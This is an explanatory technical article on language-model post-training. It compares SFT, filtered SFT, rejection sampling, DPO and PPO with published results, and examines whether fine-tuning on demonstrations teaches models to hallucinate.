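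The standard correction is to multiply each token's update by a weight $k = p/q$, where $p$ is the token's probability in the training program and $q$ is its probability in the sampling program. If $p$ is 0.5 and $q$ is 0.01, the weight is 50, and one token can dominate a batch, so developers cap the weight or discard extreme tokens. Yu and colleagues proposed a cap that is tighter for tokens the model is confident about, and it gave the best average accuracy on all three models they tested. But the cap is itself sensitive to rounding, and without a safeguard against this, average accuracy dropped from 34.8% to 29.0%.

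These experiments used maths problems with checkable answers, not human preferences. But a lab that runs RLHF on the same software has the same two sets of probabilities, even if it replaces PPO with GRPO.

### How SFT goes wrong

SFT avoids most of these failures because it trains on fixed data, with no sampling program whose probabilities could differ from the trainer's, no value network, and no reward that could be reversed. It usually fails by overfitting, which means the model fits its demonstrations too closely and does worse on new ones. A team can check for this by measuring the loss on held-out demonstrations, although Ouyang and colleagues found that this loss can rise while the model is still improving. The remedy is to stop training sooner or return to an earlier checkpoint.

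Extra SFT can also bring no benefit. When OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on the FLAN collection of academic tasks, the reward model's score for its answers levelled off after about 400,000 examples. Training beyond that point wasted compute but left a usable model.

SFT can also have silent errors, as the missing stop marker shows, and it still needs a suitable learning rate. But searching for one takes much less compute than with PPO. For the 175-billion-parameter model, OpenAI tried five learning rates with SFT but only two with PPO, because compute was limited.

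## Methods between plain fine-tuning and PPO, and what labs chose

PPO differs from SFT on demonstrations in several ways, and a lab can adopt some of them without the others, so there are several options between SFT and RL.

| Method | Who writes the answers | Who or what judges them | What happens to bad answers | When the model writes new ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on demonstrations | People | No separate judge | They play no part | Never |
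| Filtered SFT, such as FeedME | People and models | Labelers | Discarded | Before training |
| Rejection sampling | The model | Usually a reward model | Discarded | Before each round |
| Iterated SFT with editing | The model, corrected by people | The editors | Corrected | Before each round |
| DPO | Usually models | People or another model, in pairs | Less likely relative to better ones | Before training |
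| PPO | The policy | A reward model | Less likely | Before each batch of updates |

### Fine-tuning on top-rated answers

Filtered SFT trains a model on the best of its own answers. It uses the same loss as ordinary imitation, but it amounts to one round of policy improvement, the reinforcement learning step that turns a policy into one with a higher expected reward.

Suppose labelers rate a model's answers to one prompt, and a share $p$ of them earn 7 out of 7. A new model that perfectly imitated only those answers would keep their relative frequencies and never write anything else:

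$$\pi_{\text{new}}(y \mid x) = \begin{cases} \pi(y \mid x)/p & \text{if } y \text{ earns a 7} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Every remaining answer is $1/p$ times as likely as before, so the KL divergence from the old model is $\ln(1/p)$. If a tenth of the answers earn a 7, the divergence is $\ln 10$, the 2.3 nats mentioned earlier. With a reward of 1 for a 7 and 0 for anything lower, the expected reward rises from 0.1 to 1.

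Real fine-tuning stops short of perfect imitation. Write $J(\theta)$ for the chance that a partly trained model's answer would earn a 7. Because the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms,

$$\ln J(\theta) \;\ge\; \ln p + \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{new}}}\left[\ln \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi(y \mid x)}\right].$$

Training can raise the right-hand side only by making the 7-rated answers more probable. Lowering the SFT loss does this, so it raises a guaranteed minimum for $J$. With $p = 0.1$, the minimum starts at 0.1 and reaches 1 when the imitation is perfect. *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of post-training methods, includes this interpretation of SFT on curated answers as a lower bound on a reinforcement-learning objective.

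The calculation is for a single prompt, and success rates vary between prompts. A prompt on which half the answers earn a 7 moves the model 0.7 nats, and one on which a hundredth do moves it 4.6. If labelers rate 100 answers to each, the easy prompt supplies 50 training examples and the hard one supplies 1. Meta had a similar imbalance, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), when it kept only coding answers that got full marks from an earlier Llama 3 model. The filter removed a disproportionate share of the hard prompts, and benchmark scores fell. Meta fixed this by revising some answers to the hardest problems until they passed.

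### Rejection sampling

Rejection sampling avoids the imbalance by choosing the best of a fixed number of answers to each prompt, so a hard prompt contributes as many examples as an easy one. In Lambert's description, the current model generates several answers to each prompt, a reward model scores them, and the developers fine-tune the starting model on the highest-scoring ones. The simplest source of prompts is the earlier SFT data, but reusing those prompts can cause overfitting. Lambert adds that developers have published little about how they choose prompts or reward models.

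The usual formula for how far picking the best of $n$ answers moves a model is

$$D_{\text{KL}} = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

For the best of 16 answers, the formula gives $2.77 - 0.94$, or about 1.8 nats. Researchers long treated the formula as exact, but *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that it is an upper bound. The paper's simplest counterexample is a model with two equally likely answers, one better than the other. Best-of-$n$ sampling can at most double the probability of the better answer, so the divergence never exceeds $\ln 2$, or 0.7 nats, for any $n$. The formula is nearly exact when every answer is improbable. If no answer has a probability above 1 in 100,000, the error for $n = 16$ is less than 0.005 nats.

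Best-of-16 sampling shifts outputs slightly less from those of the original model than keeping the top tenth of answers does, for almost the same benefit. If the judge can rank answers without ties, an answer from the top tenth beats a fresh one from the original model 95% of the time, and the best of 16 does so 94% of the time. The same judge decides these wins, so they include any answers that a reward model wrongly prefers. A model fine-tuned on the selected answers may only partly learn to match them, or may drift in ways that neither calculation includes.

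*Llama 2* (2023) describes five successive versions of Meta's chat models trained with human preferences. Up to the fourth, Meta used only rejection sampling. After that, it ran PPO on the rejection-sampling model before sampling again. Rejection sampling tries many answers to each prompt with the same model, while PPO draws each new answer from a policy that earlier updates have already changed. Repeating rejection sampling with the latest model narrows that difference.

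Only the 70-billion-parameter model wrote the samples, which Meta also used to fine-tune the smaller models. The third version, trained only on samples from the second, was worse than earlier versions at writing rhyming poems. Meta fixed this by adding the best samples from all previous versions. The PPO stage ran for 200 to 400 iterations. Each took about 330 seconds for the largest model, for a total of roughly 18 to 37 hours. A run of that length would not have delayed a release by much, though preparing and tuning it would have taken more time.

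### Editing the model's own answers

A reward model can choose only among the answers it gets, and all of them may contain the same mistake. A person can correct the mistake and add the result to the training data. For example, InstructGPT turned a recipe into a shopping list and invented an amount for the ground beef. An editor could delete the amount and leave the rest alone. The model already gives most of the remaining words a high probability, so most of the loss would fall on the correction. A list written from scratch might differ in order and wording throughout, so much of the training would go toward differences that do not matter.

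Iterated SFT repeats this process with each new model. Schulman thought it could have come close to ChatGPT, assuming access to GPT-3.5, though he said the work would still have been "non-trivial". He told Patel that even excellent human-written answers are hard for a model to fit perfectly, and that developers need something iterative that "looks a bit more like RL". He did not describe anyone running this experiment, but his expert judgment explains why one round of demonstrations is a weak test of what supervised training can do.

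Meta had annotators edit answers on a large scale for Llama 3. They compared two answers, usually from different models, and could then improve the better one by rewriting it or by giving the model feedback. Each improved answer ranked above the original two. For conversations that used tools, such as a search engine, annotators judged each message separately. If both candidates had major problems, the annotator edited one, and the conversation continued from the corrected message. This let the model learn the later steps of a task without an early error spoiling them.

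### What DPO removes

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of answers without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derived it from the goal that PPO pursues, which is a high reward minus a KL penalty of strength $\beta$. For any reward $r$, the policy that achieves this goal best is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{init}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

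The formula takes the starting model's probabilities and raises those of high-reward answers. $Z(x)$ makes the new probabilities sum to one. Calculating it would mean adding up every possible answer, which is impractical, but the equation can also run backwards, from the policy to the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \ln \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{init}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \ln Z(x).$$

The reward-model loss uses only the difference between two answers' scores, so the $Z(x)$ term, which both share, cancels. Replacing $\pi^*$ with the model in training gives the DPO loss for a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$:

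$$L_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\ln \sigma\left(\beta \ln \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{init}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \ln \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{init}}(y_l \mid x)}\right).$$

Before training, both ratios are 1 and the loss is 0.69. With $\beta = 0.1$, doubling the probability of the preferred answer and halving that of the rejected one lowers the loss only to 0.63. The gap between the logarithms of the two ratios has to reach 10 before the model predicts the labeler's choice with 73% confidence. If each answer is 100 tokens long, a gap of 10 requires changing each token's probability by only about 5%.

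DPO needs no value network and does no sampling during training. It still uses the starting model, but only for probabilities that can be calculated in advance. Its engineering is therefore close to that of SFT, with one extra answer for each prompt.

But the loss depends only on the gap between the two answers, so it can fall while both become less likely, as long as the rejected answer's probability falls faster. The lost probability then goes to answers that nobody has compared. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three possible answers. The starting model gives the first two a probability of 50% each and never writes the third. The data contains one comparison, in which the first answer beats the second. A policy that writes the third answer 90% of the time and the first 10% of the time minimises the DPO loss. PPO could not produce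 this policy, because its KL penalty is infinite for an answer the starting model never writes.

The example shows only that the loss permits such a policy, not that training will produce it. But in a small simulation with eight possible answers, DPO raised the probability of one answer outside the data from 0.11 to 0.23. Meta also had to adapt DPO for Llama 3. It left formatting tokens out of the loss because including them could make the model repeat itself or stop abruptly. It also added a small SFT loss on the preferred answers to keep them from becoming less likely.

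### DPO and PPO on the same data

Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO matched or beat PPO, using models of up to 6 billion parameters. Xu and colleagues suspected that PPO had done badly in such comparisons because of poor settings. They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 models on 170,000 human comparisons of assistants' answers. GPT-4, used as the judge, preferred PPO's answer 42% of the time and DPO's 30%, with 28% ties. An iterated version of DPO, which trained on the model's own new answers after a reward model had labelled them, lost to PPO by 36% to 28%.

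The gap was much larger in competitive programming, where test cases can check each program. The table gives results for a 34-billion-parameter model, which had five attempts at each APPS problem. On CodeContests, it wrote 1,000 programs for each problem, checked them against public tests, and submitted 10.

| Problems solved | SFT | DPO | Iterated DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APPS, introductory | 38.6% | Not tested | 34.2% | 44.4% |
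| APPS, competition level | 3.9% | Not tested | 3.7% | 9.1% |
| CodeContests | 15.2% | 0.0% | 3.2% | 22.4% |

After one pass through the CodeContests data, the DPO model wrote many meaningless fragments of code. It had trained on correct and incorrect programs from the dataset instead of its own attempts, and the weakness in DPO's loss should matter most in that case. But iterated DPO also did worse than SFT, even though its labels came from test cases and were nearly perfect.

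PPO needed careful settings to get these results. With batches of 64 answers and without normalising the advantages, it solved only 18.0% of the introductory APPS problems, less than half as many as the SFT model it started from. Normalising the advantages brought the score back to 38.1%, and larger batches raised it to 42.3%. The rest of the gain came from slowly updating the reference model for the KL penalty towards the policy. On the 7-billion-parameter model, even the tuned PPO did slightly worse than SFT at every level of difficulty.

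Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) ran a broader comparison in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*. They trained separate copies of Tülu 2, an open SFT model with 13 billion parameters, with DPO and PPO on each of five preference datasets, using at most 60,908 examples from each. PPO scored 0.7 points higher than DPO on average across 11 benchmarks in six categories. It scored 2.9 points higher on coding but 2.5 points lower on truthfulness.

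PPO's average advantage over DPO on coding looks dependable, because PPO did better with all five datasets. Its average loss on truthfulness came largely from one dataset, where it scored 8 points lower, and with the best dataset it was 2.2 points more truthful. PPO's apparent 2.3-point advantage in safety also came almost entirely from one dataset, a collection of votes by visitors to Chatbot Arena.

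The choice of data affected scores far more than the choice of algorithm. When the researchers trained with DPO on 14 datasets, average scores ranged from 51.5 to 61.0, and several datasets left the model below the SFT model's 56.8. The best dataset was UltraFeedback, in which a language model had rated answers separately on several qualities. The next table shows the results with UltraFeedback, including a repeat of the experiment on a newer base model.

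| Average score | SFT | DPO | PPO | PPO with a 70-billion-parameter reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 2, 13 billion parameters | 56.8 | 61.0 | 62.2 | 62.8 |
| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | 61.3 | 64.1 | 64.9 | 65.8 |

On Tülu 2, DPO gained 4.2 points over SFT, and standard PPO gained 5.4. The SFT model had not seen the preference data, so we cannot tell from the table how much of these gains further SFT on the preferred answers would have produced. PPO could also lower a model's score, as it did for the Llama 3 model when Ivison and colleagues mixed more maths and coding prompts into PPO training. That model scored 58.9, less than it had before PPO.

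A test by Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024), in *Tülu 3*, makes PPO's advantage look less certain. They found that PPO scored slightly lower than DPO and took about 28 hours on two machines, while DPO took 4 hours on one. They had trained the reward model only once, without tuning it, and thought that more work might well improve PPO. DPO needed tuning too. In an earlier round of experiments, the average score of a DPO variant that adjusts for answer length ranged from 46.8 to 57.3, depending on the settings. The SFT model scored 55.7, so the worst settings lowered the score by 8.9 points, while the best raised it by only 1.6.

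Overall, the comparisons favour PPO for coding and for teams that have the resources to tune it. For ordinary instruction following, they suggest DPO gets most of the benefit with much less work. All the comparisons used models from 2024 or earlier, and most of the evaluations relied on benchmarks or other language models.

### From "DPO or PPO" to hybrids

By the beginning of 2025, *The state of post-training in 2025*, from Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, described "DPO vs. PPO" as one of the previous year's debates. It divided post-training into instruction fine-tuning, preference fine-tuning and reinforcement fine-tuning for specific tasks. A lab can use all three in turn.

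Later research treats SFT and reinforcement learning as versions of one method. Jiang and colleagues set out the argument with the gradient. Suppose a model samples an answer $y$ and receives the reward

$$r(x,y) = \frac{\mathbb{1}[\,y = y_{\text{demo}}\,]}{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)},$$

which is zero unless the answer is identical to the demonstration. A demonstration with a probability of 0.001 would then earn a reward of 1,000, but the model would write it only once in 1,000 attempts. The two effects cancel, and on average the update is the same as in SFT. No one would train a model this way, since it would almost never produce a long demonstration word for word. But the formula exposes an odd feature of SFT, which is that the implied reward is largest for the answers that the model finds least likely.

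One 2025 method in the survey, DFT, corrects this by multiplying each token's loss by the token's probability. A token with a probability of 0.01 then has a hundredth of its usual influence, so a surprising name such as "Margaret" in a demonstration would change the model much less. But a token that corrects a real error may be just as surprising, and it would lose the same influence.

Other methods combine SFT and reinforcement learning. One switches to demonstrations when the policy is performing badly and back to reinforcement learning when it improves. Another gives the model the beginning of a correct answer and lets it write the rest, applying the SFT loss to the first part and reinforcement learning to the second. Jiang and colleagues found that applied studies increasingly combined the two between 2023 and 2025. This trend suggests that researchers no longer see them as competing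 options, though a survey cannot show which method gets more from the same data.

### What other labs chose, and why

Meta dropped PPO between Llama 2 and Llama 3. Llama 3 went through six rounds of SFT and DPO. Much of the SFT data came from rejection sampling, with 10 to 30 answers sampled for each prompt. Each round began with new preference data, and DPO used mainly the latest batches, so that the answers it trained on resembled those of the current model. Meta chose DPO because, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, more complex reinforcement-learning algorithms "tend to be less stable and harder to scale". The Llama 3 developers had also tried PPO and found that DPO took less compute on large models and performed better, especially at following precise instructions.

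A simpler algorithm did not make post-training cheap. Interconnects estimates that post-training cost $10 million to $20 million for Llama 2 and more than $50 million for Llama 3.1, with a team of about 200 people. These figures are one expert's guesses, based mainly on staff and data costs. If they are right, choosing DPO over PPO probably reduces only the smaller part of the total cost.

Tülu 3, an open project of the Allen Institute for AI, combined the methods. Lambert and colleagues applied SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program that checks the answer replaces the reward model. A correct answer earned 10 points and any other answer earned nothing. About half of the 30,000 prompts were maths problems and the rest were instructions with checkable constraints. They used PPO for the RLVR stage, although they had rejected it for preference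 tuning because DPO was more efficient.

Scores for the largest model, which has 405 billion parameters, show what each stage added. AlpacaEval 2 measures how often a judge model picks the tested model's answers over a reference model's.

| Benchmark | After SFT | After DPO | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 77.5 | 79.6 | 80.7 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (chat) | 30.4 | 49.8 | 51.4 |
| MATH (competition maths) | 63.4 | 59.9 | 67.3 |
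| Safety | 87.7 | 85.5 | 86.7 |

DPO made the chat answers much better liked but lowered the maths score, which RLVR then raised above its level before DPO. The SFT model remained the best of the three on safety. The average gain of 3.2 points over SFT is therefore a poor guide to choosing a model for a particular product. A company would have had good reason to wait for DPO if it sold a chat assistant, but reason to skip it if it sold a maths tutor.

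*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes how the Chinese lab DeepSeek trained a separate specialist model for each domain, first with fine-tuning and then with GRPO, using prompts and rewards for that domain. DeepSeek's previous recipe had ended with reinforcement learning on a mix of tasks, and the lab replaced that stage entirely with on-policy distillation. In on-policy distillation, a student model writes its own answers and is trained towards the next tokens that a stronger teacher model would have favoured at each point. The student therefore learns from its own output, as in PPO, but gets guidance on every token, as in SFT, instead of one score at the end. The specialists still have to learn from rewards, but the final model can acquire their skills without another round of reward-based training.

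### Does the simpler method still ship first?

SFT is still an early stage in all four recipes, but its main purpose has changed. OpenAI's first instruction model was an SFT model that customers could use while the company worked on RLHF. For Llama 2, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V4, SFT prepares a model for further training. The Tülu 3 team did publish its SFT models, but alongside the DPO and RLVR versions and mainly so that other researchers could study each stage.

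Four recipes, only one of them from 2026, are too few to prove that every lab works this way. The most secretive developers may do something different, and OpenAI researchers sometimes skipped the supervised step even in the InstructGPT period. The evidence is stronger that a lab can now ship something better than plain SFT without waiting for PPO, as Meta did when it released Llama 3 as a finished product.

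The extra wait can also be short. DPO took 10 hours on eight GPUs for the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model and 19 hours on 64 GPUs for the 70-billion-parameter model. A lab that already has comparisons would gain only about a day, plus the time needed for tuning and tests, by releasing its SFT model first. Collecting comparisons used to be the slow part, but another AI model can now make the judgments. Interconnects puts the price at less than a cent per AI judgment, against $5 to $20 per human one. At those prices, a dataset the size of UltraFeedback would cost at most about $600 with AI judges and between $300,000 and $1.2 million with people. AI judgments carry over the judge model's biases, so a lab that needs human judgments for a specialised field or an unusual group of users still has a reason to release an SFT model while it collects them.

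## Whether imitating good answers teaches a model to make things up

The case for shipping an SFT model first rests on the assumption that it makes things up no more often than a model trained with RLHF. Schulman made the best-known argument against that assumption in an April 2023 talk at UC Berkeley, "RL and Truthfulness – Towards TruthGPT". He argued that SFT can teach a model to hallucinate even if every demonstration is true, and that reinforcement learning can correct this. The technology news site The Decoder summarised the talk. Goldberg's *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2023) sets out the argument at greater length.

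### Schulman's argument

The argument has five steps:

1. A language model carries some information about which facts it knows.
2. People who write demonstrations draw on their own knowledge, which differs from the model's.
3. If a demonstration states a fact the model doesn't know, imitating it trains the model to guess.
4. If a demonstration says "I don't know" about a fact the model does know, imitating it trains the model to withhold.
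5. Reinforcement learning scores the model's own answers, so it can discourage both habits.

Schulman's example was a question asking for the name of the Han Solo spin-off film, with the answer "Solo". If the film appeared in the pretraining text, the demonstration trains the model to use information it learned in pretraining. Otherwise, the model has nothing to connect the answer to, and it will most likely learn to produce plausible titles when answering other questions. The demonstration is correct either way, and its writer can't tell which case applies.

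The first step is plausible for simple questions, and Schulman limited it to those. He later told Patel that a base model ends up "very calibrated", because pretraining makes it put a probability on everything. Comparing a model's answers to the same question can also show that it lacks the information. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the chatbot DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, requesting a reply only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates. A user who saw only one of those dates could not tell that it was a guess.

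Goldberg restricts the argument to questions a model must answer from memory. If the task is to summarise a text, the writer and the model work from the same text, so there is no mismatch in information. The argument therefore covers only open-domain hallucination and doesn't explain why InstructGPT added a pound of ground beef to a shopping list. InstructGPT's SFT models hallucinated less than its PPO models on closed-domain tasks, the only kind measured, and one of Goldberg's readers cited this result as an objection.

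Goldberg also counts any method that scores a model's own answers from outside as reinforcement learning, which includes FeedME and rejection sampling. So even if all five steps are right, they give a lab a reason to go beyond demonstrations but don't show that it needs PPO.

### Why an imitator sounds certain

Leo Gao, who later led the study of reward-model over-optimisation, had made a similar argument in *behavior cloning is miscalibrated* (2021). "Behavior cloning" is another name for training on demonstrations. Write $h$ for the facts that the writer knows and the model doesn't. The best the model can do is to average over the possibilities:

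$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_h p(y \mid x, h)\, p(h \mid x).$$

Sampling an answer from this distribution is the same as picking a value of $h$ at random, weighted by the probability the model assigns to it, and then writing what a person who knew $h$ would have written. A person who knows a birthday states it without hedging, so the model picks a date and states it the same way.

A model may be fine-tuned on questions about people's birthdays when it has no information about those birthdays and cannot memorise them. If the people who wrote the demonstrations knew every birthday, the SFT loss is lowest when the model spreads its probability over the 365 dates and gives none to "I don't know". Its answers are then wrong 364 times out of 365 and never include any doubt. If the writers answered "I don't know" for one person in ten, the model will output that answer a tenth of the time, whoever the question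 is about.

The mismatch can also make a model underconfident. In Gao's example, a model is better at mental arithmetic than the person it imitates, so it uses a calculator too often. He considered overconfidence more dangerous because nothing signals that it has happened.

Another model can also write the demonstrations. Schulman predicted that small models trained on ChatGPT's answers would hallucinate more, since they know less than ChatGPT does. Goldberg adds that they may also copy ChatGPT's refusals on questions they could have answered themselves. These risks matter more now than they did to OpenAI in 2022, when contractors wrote its demonstrations, because many labs now fine-tune on answers from a stronger model.

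Demonstrations cannot be the only cause, however, since base models make things up too. Kalai and colleagues prove a lower bound on how often they do so for facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. Let $N$ be the number of training examples, and $s$ the share of them whose question appears only once with a real answer. For birthdays, with 364 wrong dates for each person, the error rate is almost always at least

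$$s - \frac{2}{364} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta,$$

where $\delta$ measures how badly calibrated the model is. With 100 million examples, a fifth of them one-off facts, a perfectly calibrated base model would get at least 18% of birthdays wrong. The bound assumes that the training text contains no errors, so real models may do worse.

But the bound doesn't make hallucination inevitable after post-training. A model could answer a fixed list of questions correctly and say "I don't know" to everything else. It would never hallucinate, though it would be badly calibrated in this technical sense. Post-training can move a model in that direction if it rewards the right behavior.

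### When it pays to answer

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 4, and "I don't know" earns 0. A model that is right with probability $p$ can expect

$$p - 4(1-p) = 5p - 4$$

points from answering. This is positive only if $p$ is above 0.8, so the model should answer when it is more than 80% confident and otherwise abstain. With a penalty of $c$ points for a wrong answer, the threshold is $c/(1+c)$.

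| Confidence | Expected score with no penalty | With a penalty of 1 | With a penalty of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1 | −0.8 | −3.5 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 0 | −1.5 |
| 80% | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.75 |

When wrong answers carry no penalty, answering beats abstaining at any confidence above zero. Kalai and colleagues prove more generally that abstaining is never the best response under right-or-wrong grading, whatever the model believes about the answer. They propose stating a confidence threshold $t$ in the question and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for an error, which is 1 point for a threshold of 50%, 3 for 75% (the paper misprints this as 2) and 9 for 90%.

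Nine of the ten popular benchmarks the researchers examined graded answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave it partial credit, but its rubric may still rank it below a fair answer that contains a hallucination. A lab that chooses between its models by benchmark score will therefore tend to pick the one that guesses, whether it was trained with SFT or PPO.

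The same arithmetic limits the fifth step. Tülu 3's reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, for example, also graded answers as right or wrong. This kind of reward encourages guessing more directly than SFT does, because it gives points for lucky guesses without deducting any for wrong ones.

Reinforcement learning also cannot reward a phrase the model never uses, so Goldberg suggests a lab may have to teach "I don't know" with SFT first. Schulman likewise proposed using SFT to teach the model to express uncertainty, question a false premise or admit a mistake, and reinforcement learning to teach it when to do so.

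### What happens when a model learns new facts

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested the third step directly. They used short factual questions, such as where a place is or who founded an organisation, and first measured what their base model, Google's PaLM 2-S, already knew. The model answered each question 170 times, with ten different sets of worked examples in the prompt. They classed a fact as unknown if the model never gave the right answer, which was the case for 36% of the questions. They called a fact "highly known" if the model's most likely answer was right with all ten sets.

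The researchers then fine-tuned copies of the model on equal-sized datasets with different shares of unknown facts, and tested them on other questions. The copies had learned to answer every question, so the researchers counted each wrong answer as a hallucination.

Known facts were quick to learn and unknown ones slow. The models did best after 5 to 10 passes through the data, when they had learned most of the known facts and few of the unknown ones. By 50 passes they had learned everything, and accuracy had fallen. A simple equation predicted test accuracy well, with an R² of 0.86:

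$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,k - 8.3\,u.$$

Here $k$ is the share of the dataset that consists of known facts the model has learned, and $u$ is the same for unknown facts. If half the dataset is unknown, learning all of that half should lower accuracy by about 4 points. On such a dataset, accuracy fell from 43.0% at early stopping to 38.8% after 50 passes. Unknown facts also lowered accuracy on seven types of question that were not in the training data.

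Goldberg's readers objected that fine-tuning all of a model's weights would simply teach it that the film was called *Solo*. Gekhman and colleagues' models did learn the new facts, but they got worse at answering other questions.

The finding matters less for a team that stops training early, because at 5 to 10 passes, deleting the unknown facts from the dataset made almost no difference. OpenAI trained InstructGPT's SFT models for 16 passes, which would have been too many in this experiment, although its data included far more than trivia.

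It is less clear that the models had learned to guess. When Gekhman and colleagues trained only on unknown facts, accuracy on highly known ones fell from 95.6% at early stopping to 55.8% after 50 passes. Schulman argues that models learn to make things up where they lack knowledge, but the base model could reliably recall these facts. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) reconstructs the experiment and attributes the drop to "factual forgetting", in which training on new facts damages knowledge of old ones. If that is the main cause, a lab could limit the harm without reinforcement learning by restricting how much SFT changes the model.

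Gekhman and colleagues also took a dataset in which half the facts were unknown to the model, replaced the answers to those with "I don't know", and ran SFT on it. The resulting model answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. Both versions can be scored by converting their results to counts per 100 questions.

| Demonstrations for unknown facts | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" | Score, no penalty | Score, penalty of 1 | Score, penalty of 4 |
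|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The true answer | 43.0 | 57.0 | 0 | 43.0 | −14.0 | −185.0 |
| "I don't know" | 36.3 | 22.4 | 41.3 | 36.3 | 13.9 | −53.3 |

Relabelling removed about 35 wrong answers and about 7 right ones. This would lower the model's score on an ordinary benchmark. With a penalty of 4 per wrong answer, it raises the score substantially, but both models still score below 0, which is what a model that always abstained would get. The relabelled model still answered many questions on which it was less than 80% likely to be right, because the researchers had relabelled only facts that the base model never got right. A stricter cut-off would presumably have made it more cautious. So SFT can also set the point at which a model abstains, if someone first measures what the model knows.

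The study used one base model and short questions, with no other tasks. A real SFT dataset contains long answers that mix known and unknown facts, and these answers are much harder to relabel.

### What a model falls back on

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, studied how models answer questions outside their knowledge. They reasoned that when a model cannot predict the right answer to an unfamiliar training question, it can still reduce its loss by predicting the kind of answer such questions tend to have. They expected the model to make the same blind guess on unfamiliar questions after training.

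Researchers fine-tuned two copies of Llama 2, each with 7 billion parameters, on different multiple-choice datasets. In the first dataset, the answers to unfamiliar questions were spread evenly over A, B, C and D. In the second, half were B and half were C. On familiar test questions, both models favoured the correct letter. As the questions became less familiar, the first model's guesses spread over all four letters, while the second's shifted to B and C.

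A second experiment labelled some trivia questions in the training data "I don't know". When the labelled questions were unfamiliar to the model, it learned to say "I don't know" more often as test questions became less familiar. When the same number of labels went to randomly chosen questions, the model used the phrase about equally often whether or not it knew the answer. The experiment supports the first step of Schulman's argument, since the model could not have learned the first pattern without some internal signal of what was familiar. It also supports the second and fourth steps, because a writer who doesn't know what the model knows will assign labels almost at random.

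Kang and colleagues then trained models with PPO using two rewards that differed only in the score for abstaining. Both gave 2 points for a right answer and −3 for a wrong one. Abstaining scored −3 under the first reward and 0 under the second. A blind guess among four options averages −1.75 points, so guessing blindly scores better than abstaining under the first reward and worse under the second. As questions became less familiar, the first model increasingly guessed and the second increasingly abstained.

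For long answers, the researchers needed a reward model that could recognise false statements, but training one ran into the same mismatch. They trained a "standard" reward model on biographies and plot summaries written by GPT-3.5, which included facts that the 7-billion-parameter reward model had not learned. Some answers containing such facts had high scores, so the reward model learned to overrate unfamiliar claims. They trained a "conservative" one on answers from a fine-tuned copy of the reward model's own base model, which lacked the same facts. Those answers were mostly wrong on unfamiliar topics and had low scores, so this reward model learned to give unfamiliar claims lower scores.

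| Share of stated facts that were true | SFT | PPO, standard reward model | PPO, conservative reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 47% | 53% | 64% |
| Film and book plots | 45% | 54% | 80% |

Training added 2 points for each true fact and subtracted 3 for each false one, so a statement was worth including only if it was more than 60% likely to be true. The conservative version produced about as many true facts as the standard one and far fewer false ones. When asked about *Sam and Friends*, an early puppet show, the SFT model described a small yellow dog living with a boy named Jimmy. The PPO model correctly said that it featured puppets but wrongly called it a series of short films.

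This is the best evidence here for the fifth step, but the reward measured factual accuracy with an automatic checker, whereas ordinary RLHF rewards what people prefer. The SFT model had also trained on reference texts that were not edited to fit its knowledge. InstructGPT's reward model was much smaller than its largest policy, so it probably scored many true claims that it could not verify, which would make it closer to the standard version than the conservative one.

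### Fitting the demonstrations to the model

If the problem is a mismatch between the demonstrations and the model's knowledge, a lab can change the demonstrations. Some limits are easy to write down in advance. Schulman recalls that roughly 30 examples stopped early ChatGPT from claiming to send emails. The writers all knew that the assistant could not send email, and the right response was the same whoever asked. But writers can't tell which birthdays a model has memorised, so 30 examples are unlikely to teach it where its factual knowledge ends.

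For facts, the lab has to test the model. Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, compared several ways of doing so on 3,468 prompts with human-written answers, using a base model from Alibaba's Qwen 3 family with 4 billion parameters. Their own main method, Recall Rewrite, has four stages:

1. A stronger model splits each demonstration into separate claims and writes five questions about each claim that needs factual knowledge.
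2. The base model answers each question twice.
3. A claim counts as known if at least two of the five questions draw an answer that supports it and no more than two draw one that contradicts it.
4. The stronger model rewrites the demonstration without the unknown claims, or replaces it with a refusal if too little is left.

About 79% of the factual claims passed. The other methods took less work or were less strict. FLAME replaces the human answer with one from the base model. Evidence Rewrite also starts with the base model's answer but keeps only claims that Wikipedia supports. UNIT<sub>cut</sub> keeps the human answer but removes claims to which the base model assigns a low probability. The researchers tested the resulting models on descriptions of 500 varied entities and biographies of 500 people.

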